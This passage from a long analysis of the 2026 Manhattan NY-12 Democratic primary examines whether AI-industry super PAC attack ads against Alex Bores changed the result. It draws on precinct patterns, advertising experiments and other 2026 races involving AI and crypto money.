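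That difference is about 3,800 ballots, nearly as many as Lasher's winning margin, but Upper West Siders didn't all vote for him. If he led Bores by 30 points among those extra voters, they added about 1,150 votes to his lead, roughly a quarter of his margin.

People on the Upper West Side also had a local reason to vote, because Lasher was giving up his Assembly seat there and the Democratic primary to replace him was competitive. Lange found that polling sites in that Assembly district had kept 70% to 87% of their 2025 turnout, compared with 60% for the early vote across NY-12.

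### East Side, West Side and the young neighbourhoods

Lasher comfortably won the Upper West Side, which he represents in the Assembly. Bores did not win the Upper East Side, even though he is its assemblyman. Lasher did surprisingly well there, taking many precincts that had looked likely to go to Bores. Bores did best in younger areas further south, winning Kips Bay, Midtown, Hudson Yards and, according to Hong and colleagues, most of Hell's Kitchen.

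Some of this was still a home advantage. Bores's Assembly district includes parts of Murray Hill, Turtle Bay and Midtown East as well as the Upper East Side (Fox 5 New York, *NY-12 congressional race*, 2026). But Hudson Yards and Hell's Kitchen, on the far west side of Manhattan, are well outside it. Voters' age seems to explain the pattern of his support better than geography does.

John Mollenkopf, a political scientist at the City University of New York, suggested another explanation to Hong and colleagues. He called Hell's Kitchen, Chelsea and Hudson Yards "Google land", full of young tech workers who probably knew about Bores's background and the super PAC money in the race. If he is right, a backlash against the AI industry would be most likely to show up in these neighborhoods.

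Bores should have done well there even without one. Tech workers had reasons to like a computer scientist who had written an AI law, regardless of who was attacking him. Before the vote, Lange had picked out Hell's Kitchen and Kips Bay as promising for Bores because they had younger residents, more renters and weaker local institutions.

Bores's disappointing result on the Upper East Side fits the opposite theory, that the attacks worked. Older voters viewed him unfavourably in Public Policy Polling's February survey, and he should have done better in an older neighbourhood he partly represented. But Lasher had also worked hard on the East Side. According to Lange's *The Race at the Center of Everything*, he sent thousands of households booklets on resisting Trump, along with letters from current and former borough presidents. The booklets were aimed especially at East Side Democrats who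 didn't know his record. Two East Side political clubs had endorsed him. Lange also expected Michael Bloomberg, who was very popular in the district, to be an effective counter to Bores among its professionals.

A more detailed map of the vote probably wouldn't show whether the money helped or hurt Bores. Television ads reached both sides of Central Park, so there is no neighbourhood without them to compare with the others. Digital ads and mail can be aimed at particular places, but nobody seems to have published an analysis that compares where they went with precinct results.

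### Did Bores beat expectations?

Lange predicted that Lasher would beat Bores by 45% to 37%. The actual gap was half that because Lasher finished six points below the prediction, while Bores finished two points below. The closer result therefore doesn't suggest a late surge for Bores.

Much of the difference may be due to Nina Schwalbe, a public health researcher from the West Side who wasn't in Lange's forecast but won 7%. According to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026), voters got to know her only late in the race. If many of her supporters would otherwise have chosen Lasher, his narrow margin is due more to her success than to any strength of Bores's. That would weaken Nathan Calvin's argument, which treats the few thousand votes between the two men as a measure of what the backlash achieved.

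Bores's result looks better when compared with earlier races, in which West Side candidates beat East Side ones. In 2022 the West Side's Nadler beat the East Side's Carolyn Maloney by 55% to 24%, although she had represented 61% of the redrawn district's population and he 39%, according to Ballotpedia's *Nadler defeats Maloney in final incumbent-vs.-incumbent primary* (2022). The consultant Hank Sheinkopf told Our Town, in *Will NY-12's Democratic Primary Be Another Battle* (2026), that the district had been drawn to favour Nadler and leaned towards the West Side, which has historically voted more heavily in Democratic contests. In 2025 another West Sider, Brad Hoylman-Sigal, beat the East Side's Keith Powers for borough president.

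According to Lange, the oldest rule in Manhattan politics is that the West Side candidate always wins. By that standard Bores did very well. He lost by four points, compared with 31 for Maloney, a sitting congresswoman, and his share of the vote was eleven points higher than hers.

I̶t would be a mistake to credit the AI fight with those 27 points, though.

Nadler had been in Congress for three decades and, as Bores pointed out to Our Town, won both sides of the park. Lasher was a first-term assemblyman, and even his West Side support was less secure than the rule suggests. He won his 2024 Assembly primary with Nadler's endorsement and 53% of 13,210 votes, according to West Side Rag's *Micah Lasher Wins UWS/Morningside Heights State Assembly Democratic Primary*. That is about 7,000 votes, a sixth of his 2026 total. Years earlier, he had lost a State Senate race on the West Side by fewer than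 300 votes. An East Side candidate could expect to come much closer to Lasher than Maloney came to Nadler, with or without AI money.

### Could Lasher have won without any AI money in the race?

Joan Walsh, a correspondent for The Nation who was pleased with the result, argued in *The New York City Race Where the Establishment Won* (2026) that local organising had won the race. She credited the Upper West Side's political clubs, and the co-ops and diners where its politicians meet voters. She dismissed the AI proxy war as a story the media had told itself.

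The early vote supports Walsh on organisation, but it doesn't show that the ads had no effect. Strong clubs could have given Lasher a lead that the ads then widened or narrowed. Walsh also wrote that Bloomberg's $10 million helped Lasher fight off Bores, so her account includes a great deal of outside money too.

By June 3, Lasher's campaign had raised $2.6 million, less than the campaigns of Bores ($3.7 million), Schlossberg ($3.9 million) and Conway ($6.6 million). His advantage was in the people supporting him. Governor Kathy Hochul, whose policy director he had been, appeared in an ad for him, according to City & State's *Winners & Losers* (2026). Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) reported that he also had longstanding ties to the Jewish community in a race where Israel was a key issue.

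Nadler's endorsement is the hardest of these to measure. He endorsed Lasher on February 9, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg* (2026). Leading the Future's pollster had Lasher at 8% in a survey that ended that day and at 6% about two weeks later, so these polls show no immediate jump. The endorsement may have mattered more in June, after months of mail and ads publicizing it.

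Nadler may have helped Lasher more by clearing a rival from the race. Erik Bottcher, a West Side member of the City Council, had entered and raised more than $750,000 on his first day. Over the winter holidays he switched to the race for a vacant State Senate seat, and Nadler and Hoylman-Sigal immediately endorsed him for it. Lange noted that this left Lasher as the only West Side elected official running for Congress. A second West Side official could easily have taken 4,303 votes from him.

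Together these advantages are enough to explain a narrow win for Lasher, and Lange wrote that Lasher had been the strong favourite from the start. He would probably have won if neither side had spent AI money on the race. The outcome is much less clear if only the attackers had stayed out, because Bores might still have had many of the ads supporting him, plus a few thousand more votes.

### Who gained when Schlossberg and Conway faded?

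Schlossberg and Conway together had about 40% in some February polls but finished with 17%. NY-12 voters marked only one choice, so the ballots don't record where the two candidates' former supporters went. The late polls suggest that Lasher and Bores gained about equally. Conway's former supporters may have leaned towards Lasher, who centred his campaign on opposing Trump, but that is a guess.

Before the vote, Our Town pointed out that Bores and Schlossberg, who grew up on the Upper East Side, could split the vote there. Schlossberg's 11,719 votes were enough to change the result. But if he had dropped out and each of his voters had chosen one of the two leaders, Bores would have needed more than 68% of them to win. If Conway had also dropped out, Bores would have needed about 62% of the two candidates' combined voters.

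Lasher also faced rivals from his own side of Manhattan, the West Side. Schwalbe, Dunn and Timmins together took 9,626 votes, not far short of the 11,933 that went to Schlossberg and Diep, the two candidates besides Bores with East Side roots.

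## What research on political advertising would predict

The vote count alone doesn't show how much the ads affected the result. In other races, political scientists have measured how many votes ads and other campaign messages change, often by randomly choosing who receives a message and comparing those people with the rest. If the groups are large enough, the message is the only important difference between them.

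Randomised experiments also avoid the problem of two campaigns cancelling each other out. Ads can look useless in an ordinary race only because the opponent answers them. In an experiment, the opponent doesn't know which voters received the message and can't reply to them alone, so researchers can still measure the message's own effect. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment in NY-12, so a prediction has to rely on experiments from elsewhere, which may or may not closely resemble this race.

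### How many voters do ads move?

Political advertising persuades hardly any voters in general elections. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and ads, and added nine of their own. They concluded that, on average, contact close to election day persuades no one, or at best one voter in 175. Most voters prefer one party and have already heard what the campaigns want to tell them.

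Primaries should be different from general elections, because the candidates all belong to the same party. Kalla and Broockman found seven estimates from primaries, with an average gain of 4.5 points among the people campaigns reached. They called this a clear effect, but the margin of error runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 10.4. The average also includes some very large and uncertain estimates, such as 42 points when a candidate visited voters in person. The two precise estimates were much smaller, at 0.4 points for automated phone calls and 1.4 points for mail. None of the seven estimates involved television.

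One of their own experiments took place in the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, an open race rather like NY-12. Canvassers visited voters six weeks before the election, and a week later support for their candidate was about 11 points higher among those voters. Big-city Democrats can evidently change their minds in a primary, although a doorstep conversation is much more persuasive than a commercial.

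The largest set of tests of political ads comes from the 2016 presidential campaign. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 experiments with 34,000 people. Each week, they showed some people one or two current political ads and others a car insurance ad, then asked everyone about the candidates. On average, a political ad moved voting intentions by 0.7 points in the direction its sponsor wanted, which is small enough to be chance. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)* later corrected some of the numbers, but the conclusions stayed the same.

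Coppock and colleagues also compared attack ads with positive ones, which bears on whether $8 million of attacks could have cancelled out $19 million of support. Attack ads moved voting intentions 2.8 points more than positive ads did, and ads from super PACs and similar groups moved them 2.3 points less than candidates' ads did. Neither difference was statistically significant. But 2.8 points is four times the average effect of an ad, so these experiments don't rule out that attack ads are a good deal stronger.

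These tests probably understate what ads could do in NY-12. They measured the effect of one or two more ads about some of the most famous people in the country. Manhattan Democrats saw ads about Bores for months, and many of them had never heard of him before.

Ads have larger effects in less prominent races. In general elections from 2000 to 2018, an advantage of 100 television ads had up to four times as large an effect in a House race as in a presidential race. Even so, a House candidate with a huge advantage in television advertising could expect only about one more point of the vote than if they had been badly outspent. But unlike voters in those elections, NY-12 primary voters could not use party labels to choose between candidates.

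### How quickly the effect fades

In January 2006 Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, let researchers randomly choose when his television ads would start in 18 of the state's media markets and how heavily they would run. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues tracked the results with telephone polls (*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, 2011). The ads raised Perry's standing by an average of 4.7 points in the weeks they aired, according to a summary by the research centre J-PAL (*The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*). The effect had disappeared a week later.

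If attacks on Bores wore off as fast, the $1.3 million that Think Big had spent by mid-February lost him almost no votes in June. Ads from early June onwards would have mattered most, and in that period his supporters outspent Think Big by more than three to one. On this evidence, the AI money as a whole is more likely to have helped Bores than the full-campaign totals suggest.

But the Texas ads were mild, and Perry was already well known. His main ad showed landscapes while he talked about being proud of Texas. A specific charge that an unfamiliar candidate had made money from ICE could easily affect voters for longer. In Philadelphia, Kalla and Broockman still found an effect of about nine points in the last week of the campaign, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out that the effect had faded completely.

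The early attack ads might have helped Bores on election day even if every voter had forgotten them by then, because they also brought in money to support him. Chris Larsen said the early attacks led him to pledge $3.5 million. If so, his group could still spend that money in June.

### Do attacks backfire?

Lau, Sigelman and Rovner reviewed 111 studies of negative campaigning in *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns*. Attacks made people like the attacker less in 33 of the 40 findings on how people felt about the attacker, and made the target less popular in 22 of 31 findings. Overall, the review found no reliable effect on votes in either direction.

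Political scientists call this anger at the attacker a backlash, but their findings support Nathan Calvin's case less than that term suggests. The attackers in this research were mostly candidates, who could lose votes by attacking, and that loss could offset the damage to their targets. Think Big wasn't on the ballot and had no votes to lose. Apart from the damage to attackers, the review by Lau and colleagues found a modest tendency for people to think less of the person under attack.

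Voters may be angrier at an attacker in a primary than in most other contests. Sparks's *All in the Family* compared reactions to attack ads in contests within one party and between two. Voters punished the attacking candidate more harshly within a party, where party loyalty did not hold them back. But Think Big was a super PAC, so a Democrat in NY-12 who resented it could punish it only by voting for Bores. Choosing a congressman for that reason takes more commitment than disliking a super PAC.

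In one study, a candidate gained support after being attacked. In *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning*, Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari used an online survey to ask people to vote in a mayoral race in an invented Italian town. In a two-candidate race, the incumbent got 46% of the vote when his challenger made a positive pitch and 54% when the challenger attacked him. When the challenger also shouted and pounded the table, the incumbent got about 68%.

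The mayor's gain disappeared once there was a third candidate. People who disliked the attacker had backed the mayor because there was nobody else to choose, and they could now vote for the third candidate instead. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that attacks made Bores himself more attractive.

### What an attack does for a third candidate

In the three-candidate version of the survey, nearly all the benefit of the attack went to the candidate who was neither the attacker nor the target.

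| Candidate in the invented race | Support when all three are positive | Support when one attacks the mayor |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor, under attack | 35% | 30% |
| Challenger who attacks | 29% | 17% |
| Other challenger | 36% | 53% |

Galasso and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind in a real election, the 2015 mayoral race in Cava de' Tirreni, in southern Italy. One candidate's volunteers took a positive message to 18 randomly chosen precincts and an attack on the mayor to 18 others. The main rival who neither made the attack nor was its target did 3.7 points better in the precincts that heard it. That estimate is imprecise because there were only 36 precincts, and it fell to 2.7 points when the researchers adjusted for the previous election's results.

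Lasher looks like the rival in Cava, because he hadn't paid for the ads against Bores and they didn't criticise him. But he could not expect a gain as large as the 17 points in the survey. Twelve of those points came from the attacker, and in NY-12 the attacker was a super PAC, which had no votes to lose. The other five came from the mayor, who was the target of the attack, as Bores was in NY-12, and that loss was small enough to be chance.

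In Cava, the mayor lost even less, about 0.4 points, and the attacker lost 0.8. The rest of the rival's gain must have come from minor candidates, which is odd, because attacking the mayor gave their supporters no obvious reason to leave them. The result may be partly luck. Voters may also have turned to the rival because he was more likely than the attacker to beat the mayor, an explanation Galasso and colleagues couldn't rule out.

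That second explanation would fit Lasher's case well. Voters put off Bores by the Palantir ads could have chosen any of seven other Democrats, but by June only Lasher was likely to beat him. However, Lasher wasn't entirely a bystander, because he attacked Bores in the June 4 debate and may have put off a few voters himself.

### Does it matter who paid?

A candidate gains most from an attack ad against an opponent when an independent group sponsors it. *Attacks without Consequence?* (Dowling and Wichowsky, 2015) reports this result from three experiments in which people saw the same negative ad with different sponsors. Leading the Future endorsed none of Bores's rivals, which made it even harder for voters to blame Lasher for its ads.

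Telling voters who funds the group can reduce this advantage. In an earlier experiment, whose abstract appeared on Election Law Blog, the same two researchers showed people an attack ad from an unfamiliar group and told some of them about its donors. Those who got this information supported the attacked candidate more than those who didn't.

This is probably the best experimental support for the way Bores's backers ran their campaign. Voters can't tell from the name "Think Big" who funds it, and few look up a super PAC's donors. The ads about "right-wing billionaires" and "Trump's megadonors" gave them that information, in rather loaded terms. The ads could have weakened the Palantir attack without mentioning Palantir.

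But disclosure can weaken an attack without turning it into an advantage for the candidate attacked. Dowling and Wichowsky compared people who knew about the donors with people who had seen the ad and didn't know. Showing a backlash would also require evidence that the candidate did better than if nobody had seen the ad. Disclosure seems mostly to make a group's attack about as effective as a candidate's.

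Lasher gave voters similar information about Bores's backers when he brought up Anthropic and Larsen. It is harder to infer how much that hurt Bores, because these experiments tested attack ads, and people may care less about who paid for praise.

### Why nobody can isolate the effect in NY-12

The New Republic observed that "you can't run two campaigns" with one of them as a control group. Researchers who study hundreds of races can sometimes find a substitute by comparing similar counties on either side of a television market border, which may see very different numbers of ads for the same candidates. That comparison isn't possible within NY-12, because the whole district lies in a single market, and voters in the neighbouring congressional district were choosing between different candidates.

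Comparing one week with another can also mislead, because campaigns spend in response to the polls and to each other. Think Big spent more than $2 million in about a week in early June, after several May polls had put Bores in first place. If it spent more because he was doing well, heavy attacks would tend to coincide with high support for him, and a simple comparison could make ads that hurt him look as if they helped. Ads supporting him could also look more effective than they were if donors gave more as his chances improved.

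Even with daily polling, it would have been hard to isolate the effect of the super PAC ads in June, because both sides greatly increased their spending within days of each other, Bloomberg was paying for ads for Lasher, and there were two debates.

### Applying the estimates to the attack spending

It is still possible to work out whether effects of the size found elsewhere would have been large enough to change the result. Of the available figures, the average of 4.5 points from Kalla and Broockman's primaries fits best in one important respect, because those voters had no party labels to guide them. Applying it to NY-12 takes five assumptions:

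- Think Big's ads reached all 107,890 people who voted.
- The whole attack campaign cost Bores as many points as contact gained for candidates in those primaries.
- Of the votes he lost, 60% went to Lasher, which is roughly Lasher's share of the votes that Bores didn't get.
- The ads didn't change who turned out.
- Bores's supporters, and everyone else, would have spent the same amount without the attacks.

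Bores then lost about 4,870 votes to the attacks, and Lasher gained about 2,920 of them, which moved the margin about 7,790 votes toward Lasher. Since Lasher won by 4,303, Bores would have won by nearly 3,500 if Think Big had not attacked him.

Other estimates give very different answers under the same assumptions.

| Estimate | Points Bores loses | Votes he loses | Votes added to Lasher's lead |
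|---|---|---|---|
| One or two more ads, Coppock and colleagues | 0.7 | 760 | 1,210 |
| Mail in a primary, Kalla and Broockman | 1.4 | 1,510 | 2,420 |
| *Needed to change the result* | *2.5* | *2,690* | *4,303* |
| All contact in primaries, Kalla and Broockman | 4.5 | 4,870 | 7,790 |
| Television ads while on the air, J-PAL | 4.7 | 5,100 | 8,170 |

The two lower estimates are probably too low for a campaign that lasted seven months. If each extra ad a voter saw had taken another 0.7 points from Bores, four would have been enough to beat him. The effects of repeated ads rarely add up in full, but a voter with a television could have seen far more than four. The two higher estimates may be too high, because one includes the effect of visits from the candidates and the other comes from ads that ran early in a quiet race. Effects of 2.5 points and of half that size are both well within the range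 of what $8 million of attacks might do.

Estimates of the cost of winning a vote don't help predict the ads' effect in NY-12. J-PAL put the cost in Texas at less than $5, at least for the week when the ads ran. At that price, Think Big would have moved more than 1.6 million votes in an election where fewer than 108,000 people voted. Perry's ads could influence an electorate of 14 million, whereas most people who saw a broadcast ad about Bores couldn't vote in the race.

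The assumption that the attacks prompted none of his supporters' spending matters most. If a dollar had the same effect on either side, the attacks helped Bores on balance if they prompted more than $8.15 million of that spending, meaning his supporters would have spent less than about $11.1 million without them.

Diminishing returns make that much harder. If the effect of each side's ads grew with the square root of its spending, the level of support at which the attacks made no difference is, in millions of dollars,

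(√19.26 − √8.15)² ≈ 2.4.

The attacks helped Bores only if his supporters would have spent less than about $2.4 million without them. Between $2.4 million and $11.1 million, the answer depends on how quickly returns diminish. Coppock and colleagues found that an extra ad worked about as well in swing states as elsewhere, even though people in swing states see many more political ads. That is evidence against very steep diminishing returns, but few voters anywhere have seen as many ads about a House primary as people in NY-12 did.

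### What could have measured it

Think Big could have left a random set of precincts out of its mail and digital advertising and compared their official results with those of the other precincts, much as the researchers did in Cava. An experiment on this scale is practical, since researchers have randomised an entire $8.9 million digital campaign in battleground states to measure its effect on turnout, with an average of 754 ads for each person in the group that received it.

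Leaving out individual households and then polling everyone would be harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 2.5 points on a candidate with about 35% of the vote, each group would need about

2 × 0.35 × 0.65 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.025² ≈ 5,700 people.

The two groups together would include more than one in ten of the people who voted. Good information about people's earlier opinions would reduce that number, but it would still be far larger than this race's poll samples of 300 to 910 people.

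Neither design would measure the effect of broadcast television. Because the district is in a single television market, Think Big could only have varied its ads over time, by going off the air in randomly chosen weeks while a pollster tracked opinion. A super PAC trying to beat a candidate is unlikely to stop advertising in the week before the vote for the sake of research.

Researchers could still run a cheaper experiment by recruiting Democrats in another big city who have never heard of Bores and randomly dividing them into four groups. One group would see Think Big's Palantir ad, another a pro-Bores ad about Trump's donors, a third both, and the last neither. If Bores did better among people who saw both ads than among those who saw only the pro-Bores ad, that would be evidence of a backlash among voters. Varying whether people learned who paid for each ad would also help.

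Experiments on voters can't show what Bores's donors would have done if Leading the Future had never named him. The best evidence would be the donors' own plans, especially any NY-12 budget that Public First drew up before November 17, 2025.

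## How AI money fared in other 2026 races

Leading the Future and Public First also spent money on dozens of other candidates in 2026. Comparing those races with NY-12 provides only limited evidence of how the attacks affected Bores, mainly because Leading the Future hardly attacked anyone else.

### Why both networks nearly always won

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Two had not yet faced their primaries, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost. Public First had won ten of its eleven races, losing only NY-12. Leading the Future had spent more than $24 million by then, and Public First about $20 million.

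Win rates like these are weak evidence that the money worked, because both networks mostly chose candidates who were likely to win anyway. If a group backs 26 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning, it should expect about 25 wins even if its ads change no votes. Fox News reported, for example, that Leading the Future had pledged $1.5 million to three Republicans running in reliably Republican districts, and Donald Trump had already endorsed two of them. In four Texas runoffs on May 26, the candidates with AI money won by between 10 and 38 points, according to the online tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. The 38-point win followed about $700,000 of spending, which is very unlikely to have moved the race that far.

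Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods Leading the Future copied, had a similar record. Its spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. But White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Crypto and AI groups as a whole also did worse when measured by dollars than by seats. According to White's *Election results* tracker, they got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, but 28% of their primary money went to the losing side.

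### Who else did the industry attack?

Bores is the only candidate CNBC named as a target of Leading the Future. AI super PACs of all kinds had spent about $15.3 million against candidates by election day, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). Think Big spent more than half of that, $8.15 million, against Bores. Groups that want stricter rules for AI spent some of the rest. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the Public First network spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado, and that the Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout, a Republican in North Carolina.

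So Bores is the only supporter of AI regulation whom the industry spent millions to oppose. The closest other case was in Kansas, where Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative pro-AI group, ran an ad meant to help Republican Senator Roger Marshall. The ad warned that politicians like Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would try to regulate AI "for their benefit", although neither was running there. Marshall lost, but AI groups had spent only $81,000 on the race.

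Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law, may be the best available guide to how Bores would have done without the attacks. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Wiener, who also ran for an open and safely Democratic House seat, won with Public First's support. Leading the Future seems to have left him alone, at least through his June primary. His win suggests that a candidate who wrote an AI law could get elected without the industry's hostility. But unlike Bores in Manhattan, Wiener was a long-serving state senator whom San Francisco Democrats already knew well.

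### Fiefia's win in Utah

Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whom Axios mentioned alongside Bores, ran against AI money more openly than almost anyone. A former Google salesman finishing his first term in the state House, he had proposed a bill requiring AI companies to adopt child safety protocols. A House committee passed it unanimously. It died after the Trump administration wrote to the state Senate calling it "unfixable", according to AP's *Trump Wants to Stop States from Regulating AI* (2026). On the day Bores lost, Fiefia beat Dan McCay, an incumbent state senator who had welcomed the bill's failure.

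Nobody seems to have reported any AI super PAC spending against Fiefia, so his race doesn't appear to be an example of a backlash against heavy industry spending. Leading the Future works mostly on congressional races (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). Two weeks before the vote, Deseret News (2026) put the two networks' spending in Utah at more than $1.3 million, all of it in congressional primaries. FEC records don't cover state races, so a small campaign against Fiefia could have gone unnoticed, but a large one would surely have made the news.

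McCay also had problems unrelated to AI. He had sponsored about $1 billion in subsidies to bring professional hockey to downtown Salt Lake City, outside his district, and had annoyed conservatives by pushing to change the state flag. Two other prominent Republican legislators lost their primaries the same night, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026). Fiefia credited his victory to "listening".

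His win is good evidence that a candidate can make AI regulation a central theme, defy a president of his own party and still win a Republican primary, but it doesn't show how $8 million of attack ads would have affected him.

### Most ads avoided the subject

Ads in other races make Think Big's switch from the RAISE Act to Bores's work at Palantir look less unusual. For the investigative outlet Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) studied more than 300 online video ad campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* and found that the ads often did not mention AI. In Utah, Think Big told voters that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm, American Mission, promoted Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". The closest the Gober ad came to mentioning AI was saying that he supported investing in technology to "defeat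 China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

Public First's groups did the same. In Texas they ran ads for Carlos De La Cruz, a Republican, and Colin Allred, a Democrat, and tailored the message about Trump to each audience. Neither ad mentioned AI.

Public First's groups often left AI out of their ads too, even though surveys suggest that most voters agree with Public First about regulation. This makes it harder to argue that Think Big dropped the subject only because the industry's position was unpopular. Both networks probably thought that primary voters would respond more strongly to a message about Trump. The ads for Bores were a partial exception, since several of them presented an AI super PAC as the villain.

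It also means that most of these races didn't test whether voters cared about AI policy. If people voted for Gober because he was a Trump conservative, his win doesn't show how Texans feel about state AI laws. In July, after most of the primaries, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) likewise concluded that candidates weren't clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

### The November results

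Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive general election race. Estimates of its network's spending on her range from $3.2 million in FEC records to $4.8 million in press reports. Rouhandeh (2026) reported in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that Graham had received more than three times as much from pro-AI groups as any other candidate in the country. She lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline".

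Graham might well have lost without any help from Leading the Future, so his defeat is weak evidence that a backer's money can hurt a candidate, as some of Bores's critics said about his own supporters. Andrews's nickname for Graham was about data centres, which voters had come to dislike intensely by the autumn. On election day, they voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Republicans also lost Senate races where AI groups had spent very little, as in Kansas.

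A candidate's party explains the November results much better than the source of the money does. This comparison covers only the candidates Gage named individually, which leaves out most of the safe seats.

| Backed by | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, Democrats | Jared Moskowitz | |
| Leading the Future, Republicans | | Darline Graham, Aaron Flint, Laurie Buckhout |
| Public First, Democrats | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks, Scott Wiener | |
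| Public First, Republicans | Pete Ricketts | Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer, Alex Mealer |

Guessing that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for twelve of the thirteen candidates. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night. De La Cruz and Mealer had easily won their Texas runoffs in May.

Gage also reported that two groups hostile to the AI industry, the Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, went eleven for eleven against the candidates they targeted, though one Republican senator was on both lists. She warned that most of the targets were Republicans in a Democratic wave. The exception was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in Los Angeles, and the wave can't explain his defeat. His loss is weak evidence that attacks over AI money can work against a Democrat, although he may have lost for other reasons.

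Voters may also have cared more about AI in November than in June. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cited, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Bores told a reporter that his own race had shown AI to be "at the forefront" of politics when people had thought it a minor issue. But a national poll taken in November, after months of fights over data centres, is weak evidence of what mattered to Manhattan Democrats in June.

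### Did Leading the Future regret the attacks?

Sledge found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores alone. But by late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. He suggested that the story of AI money in 2026 might turn out to be a single New York primary that "forced the industry to step away from the limelight". Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent, according to Stan.

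Leading the Future had other reasons to be cautious in the general election, so its behaviour in the remaining primaries is better evidence of what its leaders thought of the Manhattan result. Several states held primaries after June 23, and the group had $31 million available in July. If its leaders had been delighted with the result, they could have run a similar campaign against another supporter of AI regulation. They don't seem to have tried anything close to that scale, since AI groups spent only about $7 million on all their other attacks over the whole election cycle.

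Regret about the attacks on Bores can't fully explain the change, because Sledge's 5% figure also covers spending by Public First, which hadn't attacked him. Perhaps none of the remaining primaries had a target as obvious as Bores. Leading the Future also had less need to repeat the attacks if they had frightened other politicians, as they were probably meant to. The public mood had changed too. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

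Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But he was talking about AI money in general, and he doesn't run the super PAC, Leading the Future, which said after the election that it was "committed to a multi-cycle effort". According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's article, the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules. The network might have done this to attract less attention, but the practice could have begun for reasons unrelated to Bores.

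Leading the Future probably decided that the NY-12 campaign wasn't worth repeating. But even a campaign that took thousands of votes from Bores could look like a mistake if it also cost $8 million, brought in rival donors and made the network notorious.

### When other interest groups attacked

Crypto super PACs attacked more Democrats in primaries than the AI industry did, and several of their targets won. They spent $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Senate primary, which she won by nearly eight points. They also spent $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford in an Illinois House race and $2.1 million against Oliver Gilbert in Florida, and both won. White wrote that it was unclear at the time whether voters were reacting against tech money or the PACs had attacked strong candidates.

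None of these campaigns spent as much per district as the one against Bores. The campaign against Stratton came to about $600,000 for each of Illinois's 17 House districts, less than a tenth of what Think Big spent in NY-12. The campaign against Ford, in a single district, cost less than a third of what Think Big spent in NY-12.

Sherrod Brown's 2024 and 2026 Senate races in Ohio show why ads shouldn't be judged by who won. Crypto groups spent $40 million on the 2024 race, Brown lost, and Fairshake announced that he was leaving the Senate "thanks to our efforts". In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to stop him from returning, and he won. The results more likely differed because 2026 was a much better year for Democrats than because the ads went from powerful to useless in two years.

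Fairshake's behaviour gives some support to Nathan Calvin's argument about Leading the Future's silence, because a super PAC of this kind evidently likes to boast when it thinks it has won. White noted that Fairshake claimed credit almost immediately for Brown's defeat but said much less about his victory. But Fairshake's preferred candidate won in 2024, while Leading the Future had no candidate of its own in NY-12.

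The clearest case of an attack backfiring on its sponsor was in New Jersey. In February 2026, the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paid for ads against Tom Malinowski in the Democratic special primary for the state's 11th district. Malinowski considered himself pro-Israel but wouldn't support unconditional military aid. He lost to Analilia Mejia, who has accused Israel of genocide in Gaza and went on to win the seat. The ads may have helped her.

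But Malinowski still lost. If the ads did backfire, they helped a third candidate, much as happened in the Italian mayoral experiment. In NY-12 that candidate would be Lasher, who had also supported the RAISE Act. Leading the Future could therefore have failed on policy, as AIPAC did, without winning Bores any votes.

### How NY-12 differed

The two AI camps had "butted heads several times in races" by July, according to CNBC, and they later backed opposing candidates in Florida's 25th district, where Moskowitz beat Singer. But they spent far less in every other race than in NY-12, which received 42% of the two networks' primary money. In most other races only one network spent money, so those results don't show how well its ads would have done against well-funded opposing ads.

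The seat was also safely Democratic, and unlike in Fiefia's race, there was no incumbent to beat. The Democratic wave that decided many contests in November couldn't have affected a primary in June.

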